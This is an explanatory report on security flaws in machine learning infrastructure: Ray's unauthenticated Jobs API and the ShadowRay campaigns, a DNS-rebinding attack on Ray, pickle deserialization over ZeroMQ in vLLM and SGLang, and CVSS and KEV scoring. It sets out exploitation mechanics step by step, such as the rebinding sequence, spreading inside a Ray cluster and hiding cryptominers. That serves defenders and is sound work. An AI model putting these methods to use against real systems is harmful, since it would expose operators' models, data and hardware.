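# Vulnerabilities in machine learning frameworks, inference servers and orchestration software

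## The machine learning software stack and the flaws that occur in it

Developers train AI models and serve them to users with a stack of mostly ordinary software: frameworks that do the arithmetic, schedulers that spread the work over many machines, servers that answer requests, and drivers that operate the graphics processors (GPUs). Like all software, this stack has security flaws, which are separate from weaknesses in the models themselves, such as a chatbot's tendency to ignore its instructions when a user manipulates it. An attacker who breaks into the server can copy the model, read what every user types or use the GPUs for other work, all without interacting with the chatbot. The worst outcome is often remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on a machine over a network.

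Much of the stack is open source, and much of it is new. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 688 AI infrastructure projects from GitHub, the code-hosting site. Developers had started 124 of them in 2023, 142 in 2024, 262 in 2025 and 148 in the first three months of 2026 alone. (The sample came from keyword searches, so the growth means more than the total.)

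### From training to an answer

Suppose a shop wants a language model that answers customers' questions about its products. Its engineers begin with a training framework such as PyTorch, a Python library that stores the model as large arrays of numbers, called weights, and adjusts them until the model performs well. The weights take a great deal of computation to produce but are very easy to copy, which makes them worth stealing. The training process also holds some of the training data in memory, and usually a key to the cloud storage that contains the rest.

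A large model usually needs more than one machine, so a scheduler such as Ray or Kubernetes starts parts of the job on machines with free GPUs. Schedulers are designed to run the code users submit, so anyone who can submit a job can run code on the cluster. This is why it mattered that Ray shipped for years without a login. An attacker may want only GPU time, for example to mine cryptocurrency on someone else's computers, which is called cryptojacking.

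When training ends, the framework writes the weights to a model file. Developers also download model files from strangers, since adapting a published model costs far less than training one from scratch. An attacker may therefore want a victim to open a file the attacker made, rather than want to steal the victim's file.

An inference server, such as vLLM, SGLang or NVIDIA's Triton, is software that loads a trained model and answers requests to it. It holds the model's weights, every prompt and answer that passes through, and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the server does not process the same text twice. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so several processes, sometimes on several machines, each compute a part and exchange results. Some servers do this through ZeroMQ, a messaging library that by default does not check who is at the other end of a connection.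 The server therefore has one interface for users and others for its own processes, and developers have tended to secure only the one for users.

The shop's customers reach the inference server only through an application built with a framework such as LangChain or Langflow. The application assembles prompts, connects the model to tools and holds the passwords for those tools. To find the right product description, it queries a vector database. The database stores passages of text with lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and it returns the passages closest to the question. An attacker who gains access to the database can read the shop's internal documents. The application then sends the finished prompt to a gateway such as LiteLLM, which routes requests among several models and providers, holds the access keys for all of them and tracks spending.

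Most of these programs run in containers, which are isolated environments that share the host's operating system kernel, the core of the system that controls memory and hardware. A program in a container cannot normally use the GPU, so a container toolkit makes the device and its driver's files available inside. The GPU driver runs partly in the kernel. A flaw in the toolkit or the driver can permit a container escape, in which an attacker inside a container gains control of the host machine. If a cloud provider rents that host to several customers at once, the attacker can also read the other customers' model weights and prompts.

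### The recurring kinds of flaw

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, reviewed 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model components, and found no coding weakness unique to language models. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. The ranking is rough because the keyword filter also caught 35 advisories about unrelated packages.

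The simplest flaw is missing authentication, in which a program does something sensitive for anyone who can reach it. vLLM has an access-key option, but vLLM's *Security* warns that the key protects only URL paths that begin with /v1. On the same server, callers without a key can run the model through /invocations and halt it through /pause.

In code injection and command injection, a program builds code or a system command from text that an outsider supplied and runs it. Langflow had such a flaw in versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). An attacker without an account could chain several of its interface functions to execute code.

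In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chose, often one inside the server's private network. When a model running on vLLM accepts images, a user can send a web address instead of an image, and the server will fetch it even if it leads to an internal administration page. The maintainers recommend setting a list of permitted domains. They also suggest turning off redirects, because a permitted site could redirect the server to a forbidden address. Dong and colleagues counted 11 SSRF flaws of this general pattern across seven projects.

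Memory errors mostly occur in C, C++ and GPU code, where programmers manage memory by hand. One type is the out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes outside the space reserved for the data. For example, if a model file's header lists ten entries but the file contains a thousand, a loader that doesn't check the number may reserve room for ten, copy all thousand, and overwrite whatever is next in memory. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who chooses the overflowing bytes well can sometimes make it run the attacker's instructions. Memory errors are not among the ten most common categories that Shifat and colleagues list, probably because 258 of their 295 advisories concern Python and JavaScript packages, and those languages manage memory automatically.

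Deserialization rebuilds program objects from bytes received or read from disk. LLaMA-Factory, a tool for adapting published models, let users name an adapter (a small set of add-on weights) and passed the file to PyTorch's loading function without a safety check, so a malicious adapter could run code on the machine. Dong and colleagues then found a variant of this flaw in ms-swift, a similar tool with different code, which passes the user's choice through a system command before it reaches the same function.

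### Why loading a pickle can run a program

PyTorch's loading function could run code because PyTorch's usual file format relies on pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. The problem arises because pickle can save nearly any Python object. Copying an object's fields is not always enough to restore it, so pickle lets a class specify a function and the arguments to call it with. When the object is loaded, Python imports the function and calls it.

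A legitimate file might contain the recipe "call Fraction with 3 and 4", and loading it returns the fraction three quarters. The module's official documentation, Python's *pickle*, harmlessly demonstrates how a malicious file could work, using a short handwritten file whose recipe amounts to "call the function that runs system commands, with the text echo hello world". Loading this file displays "hello world" on the screen. In both cases, Python looks up a function by name and calls it. An attacker doesn't need to put any code in the file, because pickle stores functions by name only and the dangerous ones come with every copy of Python.

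If the same text is in a JSON file, the loader returns the string "echo hello world" and does not run it, because JSON cannot express a function call. It can express only numbers, strings, true, false, null, and lists and dictionaries of these. Safetensors, a format for weights, works on the same principle, with a JSON header that describes the arrays, followed by the raw numbers. A program could still use the string unsafely after loading it, and a loader written in C++ could still have a memory error.

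The Python documentation also demonstrates a partial safeguard, a loader that refuses any name outside a short list. Its effectiveness depends on how well the list is chosen.

### Network binding and the trusted network

Two processes of the same server can safely exchange pickle data as long as nobody else can send bytes to either one. Who else can send bytes depends first on network binding. A computer usually has several network addresses. One is 127.0.0.1, which always means "this machine" and cannot be reached from other computers. Others might belong to the data center's private network or the public internet. When a program binds a service to 127.0.0.1, the operating system accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. When it binds to 0.0.0.0, the operating system accepts connections at every address the machine has, so only firewalls and network layout keep outsiders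 away. A service is exposed if it can be reached from the public internet, whether or not anyone has compromised it.

Developers of machine learning software often add no further protection because they assume that its internal parts run only on a trusted network. PyTorch's facility for communication between machines, by design, has no authorization protocol, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. This is defensible on a sealed cluster, but the developers who assume the network is trusted are not the people who must keep it that way. A vLLM flaw from 2025 shows how those people can fail without doing anything obviously wrong.

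vLLM offered an option, --kv-ip, for the address on which machines exchange KV cache data. An operator who entered a private address would naturally expect the service to stay on the private network. According to the official record, MITRE's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2025), PyTorch used that address only on the connecting side, and the listening side accepted connections on every interface regardless. The messages that arrived there went through pickle. Version 0.8.5 forces the listener onto the private address. The flaw affected only one optional component together with an older engine.

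The danger of an open socket depends on what the program does with a connection. In every multi-machine vLLM deployment, the main host bound a ZeroMQ socket to all interfaces, and anyone who connected would receive its broadcasts. *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment*, an entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, describes the leaked data as internal state of no use to an attacker.

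Attackers can sometimes reach a service even when it is bound to the correct address. An engineer may open a firewall port for debugging and forget to close it, or an attacker may take over one container and use it to reach other services on the trusted network. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) can reach even a service bound to 127.0.0.1 if it answers ordinary web requests, because the forged request comes from the machine itself.

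### CVE, CVSS and the KEV catalog

The vLLM flaw is CVE-2025-47277. A CVE is the public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. A software maker, an open-source project or another authorized body assigns it and publishes a record with a description and at least one reference. The record for this flaw also gives a CVSS score of 9.8. CVSS scores rate severity from 0 to 10, based on how a flaw is reached and what it allows. Red Hat, which ships vLLM in its products, rates the same flaw 7.5 in *CVE-2025-47277*. The numerical values below come from *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022).

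| Metric | CVE record | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (from where?) | Network, 0.85 | Adjacent network, 0.62 |
| Attack complexity | Low, 0.77 | High, 0.44 |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Action by a victim | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Scope (does harm cross a security boundary?) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability | High, 0.56 each | High, 0.56 each |
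| Score | 9.8 | 7.5 |

The first four numbers measure how easy the attack is. For the CVE record's values, their product times a constant, 8.22, is 3.89. The three losses combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, or 0.915, which is multiplied by a second constant, 6.42, to give an impact of 5.87. The sum of the two results is 9.76, which the standard rounds up to 9.8. Red Hat's values give the same impact but reduce the ease of attack to 1.62, so the rounded score is 7.5.

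Mathematicians chose the equation's constants only to fit severity labels that experts had given to real flaws. When Mell and colleagues compared its scores with the judgments of 12 experts, the average discrepancy was 0.13 points. The equation is fine, and the two scores differ because their inputs differ. Red Hat assumes an isolated network, as vLLM's documentation requires, and argues that an attack needs a badly configured one. The *User Guide* for CVSS version 3.1 gives this position some support, since it extends "adjacent" to limited-access networks such as VPNs. But the base score is supposed to describe a flaw apart from any particular deployment, and here the listener ignored the address that the operator had configured. A score of 9.8 therefore seems better for the software itself, although 7.5 may well be more accurate for a Red Hat customer with an isolated cluster.

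Neither number shows whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability, but the KEV catalog, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists those known to have been exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. A failed attack on a decoy machine counts as evidence, but scanning and researchers' demonstrations do not.

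The catalog includes the Langflow flaw. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* reports that it also includes a command injection flaw in LiteLLM with a score of 8.7. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes seven additions in early September 2026, including flaws in LiteLLM, the workflow scheduler Kestra and the Python web toolkit Starlette. These flaws are a small part of the catalog. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, 41 of them Microsoft flaws, compared with 224 additions in the same period of 2025.

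Since June 2026, US federal agencies no longer have to prioritize patches by CVSS score. A new directive (CISA, 2026) instead has them weigh four factors: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much control a successful exploit would give. When the vLLM record was published in May 2025, CISA's annotation listed the flaw as having no known exploitation, being automatable and giving an attacker total control. Only the operator could supply the remaining factor, whether the system was publicly exposed.

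The catalog's entry conditions leave a gap that matters particularly for machine learning software. If maintainers regard open access as the intended design, there may be no CVE identifier and no update to install. CISA's conditions then exclude the problem from the catalog, no matter how many attackers exploit it.

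## Ray: a cluster scheduler that runs code for anyone who can reach it

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a Python program over many machines, sometimes thousands. The company Anyscale maintains it. In October 2025, Ray joined PyTorch and vLLM under the PyTorch Foundation, as the Linux Foundation announced in *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025).

One machine in a Ray cluster, the head node, keeps track of the others, called worker nodes. To train a model, an engineer sends the head node a job, essentially a command such as "python train.py", and Ray starts it. The program can then use Ray to run parts of itself on other machines. Ray finds machines with enough free processors and GPUs, or uses a particular machine if the program names it. The engineer follows all this on the dashboard, a web page that the head node serves on port 8265. The Jobs API, which accepts jobs on the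 same port, takes any system command, whether or not it involves Python.

Ray gives its users remote code execution by design. Its maintainers explain in the security documentation that Ray runs whatever code it receives and cannot distinguish a tuning experiment from a rootkit installation. The security company Bishop Fox found that the Jobs API, through which users submit code, required no login by default. Even administrators who turned on Ray's encryption certificates could not give users different permissions, such as letting some view the dashboard but not run code.

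### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

The companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) announced fixes for four of them and called all five "bugs rather than vulnerabilities". The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, is that Ray requires no login, and it has a CVSS score of 9.8. Its public record, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), includes the maintainers' reply that the report is irrelevant because the documentation restricts Ray to a strictly controlled network. The record is also marked "disputed", which means the CVE program takes no side.

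The maintainers have a reasonable case for isolating the network, because Ray does not separate the jobs in a cluster. A user with a valid login could still read a colleague's data, and anyone who needs real separation has to build it outside Ray. This justifies a firewall, but it doesn't show that a login would be useless. Relying on isolation also assumes that operators know what the documentation requires. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, the report that revealed the first attacks, describes ready-made deployment templates on GitHub that made the dashboard listen on every network interface. The industry experts Oligo consulted did not know that the dashboard included a Jobs API.

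Some users knew that Ray was open and asked for a login. In a thread on Ray's forum, *Securing the Ray clusters*, one user described Ray as "essentially wide open" and asked about plans for authentication. The reply was that Ray had no authentication and no current plans to add it, but that feature requests were welcome. According to Oligo, Anyscale accepted by early 2024 that the missing authorization was technical debt, but postponed the work because it was complex and could break existing clusters. That is an understandable engineering reason for the delay, but it is rather different from claiming that the report was irrelevant.

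Oligo argues that the "disputed" mark did harm, because many scanners skip disputed CVEs and so never warned the people running Ray. There is decent evidence for this. When Oligo looked in March 2024, the OSV database had no entry for the flaw. Red Hat opened its tracking entry, *Bug 2387122 (CVE-2023-48022)* (2025), in August 2025. The Python community's advisory database published its entry, *PYSEC-2026-517* (2026), in June 2026, about two and a half years after the CVE.

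However, this holds only for scanners that compare a list of installed packages with a list of known flaws. Companies that scan the internet for open services could still detect Ray, and one of them, Censys, warned its customers on 28 March 2024 in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), despite the dispute. Even without the "disputed" mark, a package scanner would have struggled to give useful advice. The CVE record lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, because the report named only those, so a scanner that took the list literally would have passed later versions that behaved the same way. For two years, there was also no version with a login to upgrade to. The "disputed" mark probably left users unwarned, but the missing fix mattered at least as much.

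### The first ShadowRay campaign

In March 2024, Oligo reported attacks that it named ShadowRay and described as the first known exploitation of AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure. Oligo dates the start of the attacks to September 2023, but that date is uncertain. The earliest cryptocurrency miner that the researchers noticed dated from 21 February 2024. They then found that an address involved in the attacks had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, and inferred that the break-in might have begun then, before anyone had published the flaw. However, the port being open in September doesn't rule out a later break-in.

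The attackers got in by submitting jobs. Some of these contained a short Python program, encoded to hide its purpose, that only looked up a web address belonging to Interactsh, a free tool for security testers. The attackers could see from the lookup that their command had run, and on which machine. They then opened reverse shells, in which the victim's machine connects out to the attacker and accepts commands over that connection. Firewalls tend to be stricter about incoming connections than outgoing ones. Some of the miners ran only in memory and left no file on disk.

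Ray's job history showed Oligo that the attackers had printed the file of password hashes on some machines. For most of the other secrets, Oligo had evidence only that the attackers could access them. These secrets included database passwords, private SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack. A Hugging Face token could have let the attackers replace a company's published model with a malicious one, but Oligo does not report that anyone did this.

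The mining is better documented because miners have to report to a shared pool, and pools publish rankings. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 miners. Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters by then, and it estimated that the machines and computing power involved could be worth almost a billion dollars. The attackers' income was surely a small fraction of that.

### The second campaign

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), published on 18 November 2025, described a new campaign by different attackers. The researchers, also at Oligo, had noticed it early that month and thought it might go back to September 2024. The main group called itself IronErn440.

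The attackers got in much as before, by sending small test jobs across the internet and waiting to see which servers called back. The dashboard shows the output of every job, including error messages, so when a malicious job failed, the attackers could see why and send a corrected one. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote much of the attackers' code, judging by its tidy explanatory comments and pointless status messages.

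The attackers spread within a cluster by using Ray as its designers intended, without needing another flaw or a stolen password. Their program got a list of all working machines from Ray, then submitted one task for each machine, set to run only there. To spread between clusters, they made the hijacked machines send test jobs to other Ray servers to find new victims.

They also took more trouble over hiding. The program counted a cluster's processors and requested 60% of them, which left enough for the owner's work to continue. The miner had the name of a routine system service, and its traffic looked like ordinary encrypted web browsing. On one machine it occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPU as idle, since Ray was not tracking the process that used it. (The disguise was uneven. Elsewhere the researchers saw processors running at 99 or 100%, which a watchful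 owner would notice.)

Every 15 minutes, each infected machine fetched the current version of the attackers' scripts from a project on the code-hosting site GitLab. GitLab removed the project on 5 November after Oligo complained. The attackers reappeared on GitHub on 10 November, lost their account there on 17 November, and had a new one within two hours.

Mining again seems to have been the main aim, and rival groups competed for the machines. IronErn440's scripts killed other miners and blocked their connections to mining pools. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also copied database passwords, including one that gave full control of a company's production database, and used some machines to flood other servers with traffic. On one server they had access to a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source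 code, models and datasets, but Lumelsky and Elbaz do not say whether the attackers took it.

### What the figure of 230,000 servers counts

The same report is the source of the often-repeated figure of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. The figure comes from Shodan, a search engine that continually tries internet addresses and records which services answer. Shodan counts a server if its Ray dashboard responds, which shows only that strangers can reach it. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised, but did not say how large a portion. They also noted that some were honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attacks.

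The size of the increase is also unclear. In one place, the report compares a total of "over 200,000" with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. But its map caption calls the increase tenfold, which would imply a starting figure of 20,000 or more. Exposure clearly grew a lot after Oligo's first report had made the danger public.

News coverage has sometimes reported exposed servers as compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that many of the exposed servers belong to startups and research labs, but SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* reported that many servers belonging to startups and research organizations had been compromised. There is no published count of the compromised servers in the second campaign.

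### CVE-2025-62593: an attack through the developer's browser

Both campaigns depended on servers that their owners should have kept off the internet, so the maintainers could still argue that a controlled network would have prevented the attacks. The next flaw is harder to reconcile with that position because it threatened developers running Ray on their own laptops, where outsiders could not connect to it.

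An outsider cannot connect to 127.0.0.1 on someone else's machine, but that person's web browser can, and it runs scripts from every page it visits. Ray's developers had anticipated this and made Ray reject any request to submit data, including a job, if its User-Agent header began with "Mozilla". Browsers send this header to identify themselves, and for historical reasons all common browsers begin it with that word. In a code comment, the developers called the test "very weak" but argued that a script in a browser could not change the header.

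OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-62593, explains why this was wrong. The web standard for such requests allows scripts to set the User-Agent, and Firefox and Safari follow it. A bug in Chrome prevents scripts from doing so, which happened to protect Chrome users.

Changing the header was not enough by itself, since browsers restrict what a page from one site can send to another. The attacker gets around this with DNS rebinding. DNS is the system that translates a site's name into a numerical address, and browsers tell sites apart by their names and ports, without regard to the address behind the name. The attack then goes as follows:

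1. A developer who is running Ray opens a page on the attacker's site, which uses the same port number as Ray. The browser looks up the site's address and loads the page.
2. The attacker, who controls the DNS records for the site, changes the address to 127.0.0.1.
3. A script on the page makes another request to its own site. The browser looks up the name again, gets the new address, and connects to the developer's own machine.
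4. The name and port are the same as before, so the browser sees nothing unusual and lets the script send what it likes. The script replaces the User-Agent, Ray concludes that the request does not come from a browser, and the attacker's job runs.

A malicious advertisement could do the same on a site that the developer trusts. The attacker could also substitute the address of another machine on the company's network and reach a Ray cluster there through the browser. A cluster on the kind of private network that the maintainers prescribe could therefore still accept commands from a web page if someone inside the network loaded that page.

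This time nobody disputed the flaw, which scores 9.4 on version 4 of the CVSS scale. A researcher at Oligo had suggested the header trick, and one at the security company Socket added the rebinding and demonstrated the whole attack. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. piwheels' *ray* dates that release to 21 November 2025, five days before the CVE appeared. According to Ray's release notes, the maintainers also backported browser-check improvements to the older 2.51 series.

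### The KEV listing and a botnet's failed attempt

Almost nine months later, on 17 August 2026, CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its KEV catalog. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. CISA did not describe the attacks, and it listed the flaw's use in ransomware campaigns as unknown. The entry does not cover CVE-2023-48022, which attackers exploited in both ShadowRay campaigns.

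Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet* reports that the operators of RondoDox, a network of hijacked devices, first tried CVE-2025-62593 on 24 November 2025. This was two days before the CVE was published, so they must have been following researchers' demonstrations as well as official records. Their attempt seems to have been built wrongly, because the request had a User-Agent that began with "Mozilla", which Ray rejects. The security company Bitsight, which used honeypots to follow RondoDox, saw the operators try 174 different exploits in nine months and drop nearly half of them after a single day.

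RondoDox didn't need the browser trick, because it contacted servers directly over the internet rather than through a victim's browser. By imitating a browser, its operators triggered the only check that Ray had. Any Ray server without a login would have accepted an ordinary request with a different User-Agent, as in the ShadowRay campaigns.

CISA can add a flaw to KEV after even a failed attack on a decoy, so the listing doesn't prove that anyone has successfully exploited this one. CISA has not said whether it relied on Bitsight's observation or on something more serious. Updating is sensible either way, because a working demonstration has been public since 2025.

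### Token authentication

Version 2.52.0 also gave Ray its first built-in login for the dashboard and the Jobs API. Saglam (2025), writing for Anyscale in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, explains that all of a cluster's machines and users now share a secret token, and Ray drops any request without it. The token also protects against DNS rebinding, because a browser stores it under the dashboard's hostname and so would not send it with a request to the attacker's site.

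Token authentication was off by default in Ray 2.52.0, although Saglam had written that it would ship as "an opt-out", which suggests that it would be on. An operator had to set RAY_AUTH_MODE to "token" before starting the cluster. Within a week, the default had its own advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-GX77-XGC2-4888* (2025). A cluster that someone had updated to 2.52.0 and otherwise left alone would still run jobs for anyone who could reach it.

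According to Ray's guide to token authentication, version 2.59 turned the login on by default, but only for local clusters, meaning those that a Python script starts on the developer's own machine. pepy.tech's *ray* dates that release to 2 October 2026. When an operator starts a head node from the command line, Ray uses a token if it finds one. Otherwise, it prints a warning and starts without a login. The new default therefore doesn't cover many of the large shared clusters that the ShadowRay attackers targeted.

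Version 2.61 is to extend the login to every cluster. Under the stricter rules in Ray's development documentation, a head node without a token will not start and a machine with the wrong token cannot join. Operators can still switch the login off, but must do so explicitly on every machine. The change was not yet in force in late November 2026, when the newest version on PyPI, the site from which Python users install packages, was 2.60.1. The rollout has been slow because every machine and every user needs the same token once the login is on, and a cluster whose operator has not distributed it will stop working.

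The token never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the operator sets up encryption. It also gives everyone who has it full access, so it does not resolve Bishop Fox's complaint about permissions. The maintainers still tell operators to keep Ray on an isolated network and treat the token as an extra layer of protection. Some vendors now do part of this for the operator. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, for instance, automatically applies network isolation and a login to each Ray cluster.

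Old versions will also be in use for some time. Versions 2.53 to 2.58 made up at least half of all Ray downloads in the three months to early October 2026, according to pepy.tech, whose count includes downloads by automated test systems. These versions all have token authentication but leave it off by default.

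## SGLang: unsafe message sockets copied between inference servers

Unlike Ray, which is designed to run code its users submit, an inference server only has to accept text or images and return an answer. Yet from 2024 onward, researchers repeatedly found ways to run commands on inference servers, mostly through the connections between a server's own processes. SGLang, an open-source inference server hosted by the non-profit LMSYS, has one of the longest records of such flaws. Its maintainers say that it runs on more than 400,000 GPUs.

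### Why one model needs many processes

LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes starting SGLang with Ling-2.6-1T, a model with about a trillion parameters, on eight GPUs. The weights took up 120 GB on each GPU, nearly a terabyte in total. Each GPU has its own process, which holds one share of the weights, and all eight processes work on the same request together. Other processes convert text into numbers and select which requests to run together. Large installations also divide the work among machines, so that some process prompts, some generate answers and some convert images into numbers for the model.

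The GPUs exchange large arrays through specialized libraries such as NVIDIA's NCCL. The processes also send each other short messages, such as a new request and its settings, and many servers use ZeroMQ for these. Each message starts out as a Python object, but ZeroMQ carries only bytes, so its Python library offers a function, recv_pyobj, that receives the bytes and rebuilds the object with pickle. This saves developers from defining a message format. However, a pickle can specify any function for Python to call, so anyone who can deliver a message can decide what the receiving process runs.

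Orca Security, a cloud security company, traced such an attack through SGLang's image generation server, where Orca researcher Igor Stepansky found CVE-2026-3059 in February 2026. Starting the server also started a broker, which accepted batches of jobs over ZeroMQ. The broker listened on every network interface, on the port one above the server's own (30001 by default). SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it. An operator who had restricted the main server to one address would still have had an open broker.

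The broker passed each incoming message straight to pickle without checking who had sent it, so an attacker could take over the process with a single message. The code caught errors from malformed messages, but only after pickle had carried out the instructions inside them.

### ShadowMQ

Oligo Security first noticed the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on language models. Oligo's researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. They named the pattern ShadowMQ and attributed it to developers copying code between projects.

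Some of the copying is well documented. SGLang's vulnerable file began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Such reuse is normal in open-source software, and SGLang's PyPI page credits vLLM and five other projects for designs and code.

The evidence of copying is weaker for Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM. Oligo found similar code there but did not identify a file copied from another project. The dangerous step is a single call to a popular library, so different teams could easily have written it independently. Oligo's conclusion that the whole chain arose because "one project copied another's code" therefore seems too strong. Tracking down every copy of one bad file would not solve the whole problem, because developers can also call the same convenient but unsafe function in original code.

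Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to production inference servers, but many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and Oligo did not say how many of the sockets passed messages to pickle.

The four projects that fixed their flaws did so in different ways:

| Project | CVE | Disclosed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | JSON in place of pickle |
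| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | A new engine as the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Message signing |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | msgpack in place of pickle |

Meta's and Modular's fixes are the most thorough. Msgpack is a binary format that stores much the same kinds of data as JSON in less space. Neither format can represent a function call, so a message from a stranger might cause errors in the server but cannot directly make it run a command. However, developers have to write code to convert each object into plain data and back.

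NVIDIA's fix uses HMAC, in which the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender computes a short code from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. This blocks messages from anyone without the key. Pickle itself remains unsafe, however, so an attacker who steals the key or takes over a process that has it could still send a malicious pickle to the other processes.

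vLLM's new engine protects users who accept the default, but anyone who keeps running the old engine keeps the flaw.

When Oligo published its findings, Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft, was still vulnerable. SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged the problem, but Oligo considered their fixes incomplete.

### SGLang's flaws in 2026

On 5 November 2025, about six months after the vLLM flaw was disclosed, SGLang's developers added the broker that Stepansky attacked. He reported the broker's flaw on 4 February 2026 to the maintainers and to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports between researchers and software makers. CERT/CC tried several times to reach the maintainers and got no reply.

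CERT/CC published the flaw on 12 March, along with two others. CVE-2026-3060 was the same mistake in the connection between the machines that process images and the rest of the server. It and the first flaw both scored 9.8 but affected only operators who had turned on the relevant feature, so ordinary text-only servers were safe. CVE-2026-3989 was in a debugging script that replays the record of a crash. An attacker would have to plant a malicious record and get someone to open it, so Orca rated this flaw lower, at 7.8.

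Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC had already written a patch that made the broker listen only on 127.0.0.1, which was enough to stop attacks from other machines. The patch also switched the messages to msgpack, but fell back to pickle for any message that msgpack could not decode, so that older components would keep working. A malicious pickle would trigger this fallback, so the new format alone would have given no protection. According to CERT/CC, all three flaws were fixed in version 0.5.10, which was released on 5 April (SGLang, 2026).

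Three days before the release, CERT/CC had notified the maintainers of three more flaws, all in the image generation software. It again received no response, and no patch was available when CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) appeared on 18 May. CVE-2026-7301 involved another ZeroMQ socket that passed messages to pickle, this time in the scheduler, which listened on all interfaces by default. CVE-2026-7302 let an attacker write files anywhere the server had permission to, by putting directory changes in the name of an uploaded file.

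CVE-2026-7304 was harder to fix by changing the message format. SGLang has an option that lets a request include Python code to adjust how the model chooses the next word. The server loaded that code with dill, an extension of pickle, without checking who had sent it. Because the feature is meant to run code from requests, it can be safe only if the operator trusts everyone who can send them.

In Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*, the discoverers of the May flaws say they had also found CVE-2026-3059 independently. Two teams found the same flaw, which suggests that attackers could have found it too.

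In July the same mistake turned up in the part of SGLang that supports "mixture of experts" models, which are made up of many smaller networks, called experts, that operators can spread over several GPUs. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reports that an optional backup component opened a ZeroMQ socket on an external address and unpickled any data it received. *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a score of 9.1. The maintainers did not respond to this report either.

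Two weeks later, on 30 July, CERT/CC published six more flaws, found by Apoorv Dayal, again without a patch:

| CVE | What an attacker could do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-15969 | Run code by uploading a malicious adapter | None listed |
| CVE-2026-15971 | Run code through a debugging tool | Tool switched on |
| CVE-2026-15974 | Read local files or reach internal services through an image address | Image generation in use |
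| CVE-2026-15976 | Run code through a malicious weights file | Server loads weights from the attacker's repository |
| CVE-2026-15977 | Read access keys from a status page | Only the administrator's key set |
| CVE-2026-15978 | Copy all the model's weights | No access keys set |

Most of these flaws were in the web interface, so blocking the ZeroMQ ports would not have protected against them. With CVE-2026-15977, the server's status page revealed access keys and details of its encryption key file if the operator had set a key for administrators but none for ordinary users.

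SGLang can send a model's weights directly to another machine through NCCL. This avoids reading them from disk, which took more than eight minutes, or 94% of the total start-up time, in LMSYS's test. On a server that had no access keys, CVE-2026-15978 let anyone who could reach it use two of its web functions to set up such a transfer and receive the whole model, without running any code.

### Why blocklists for pickle fail

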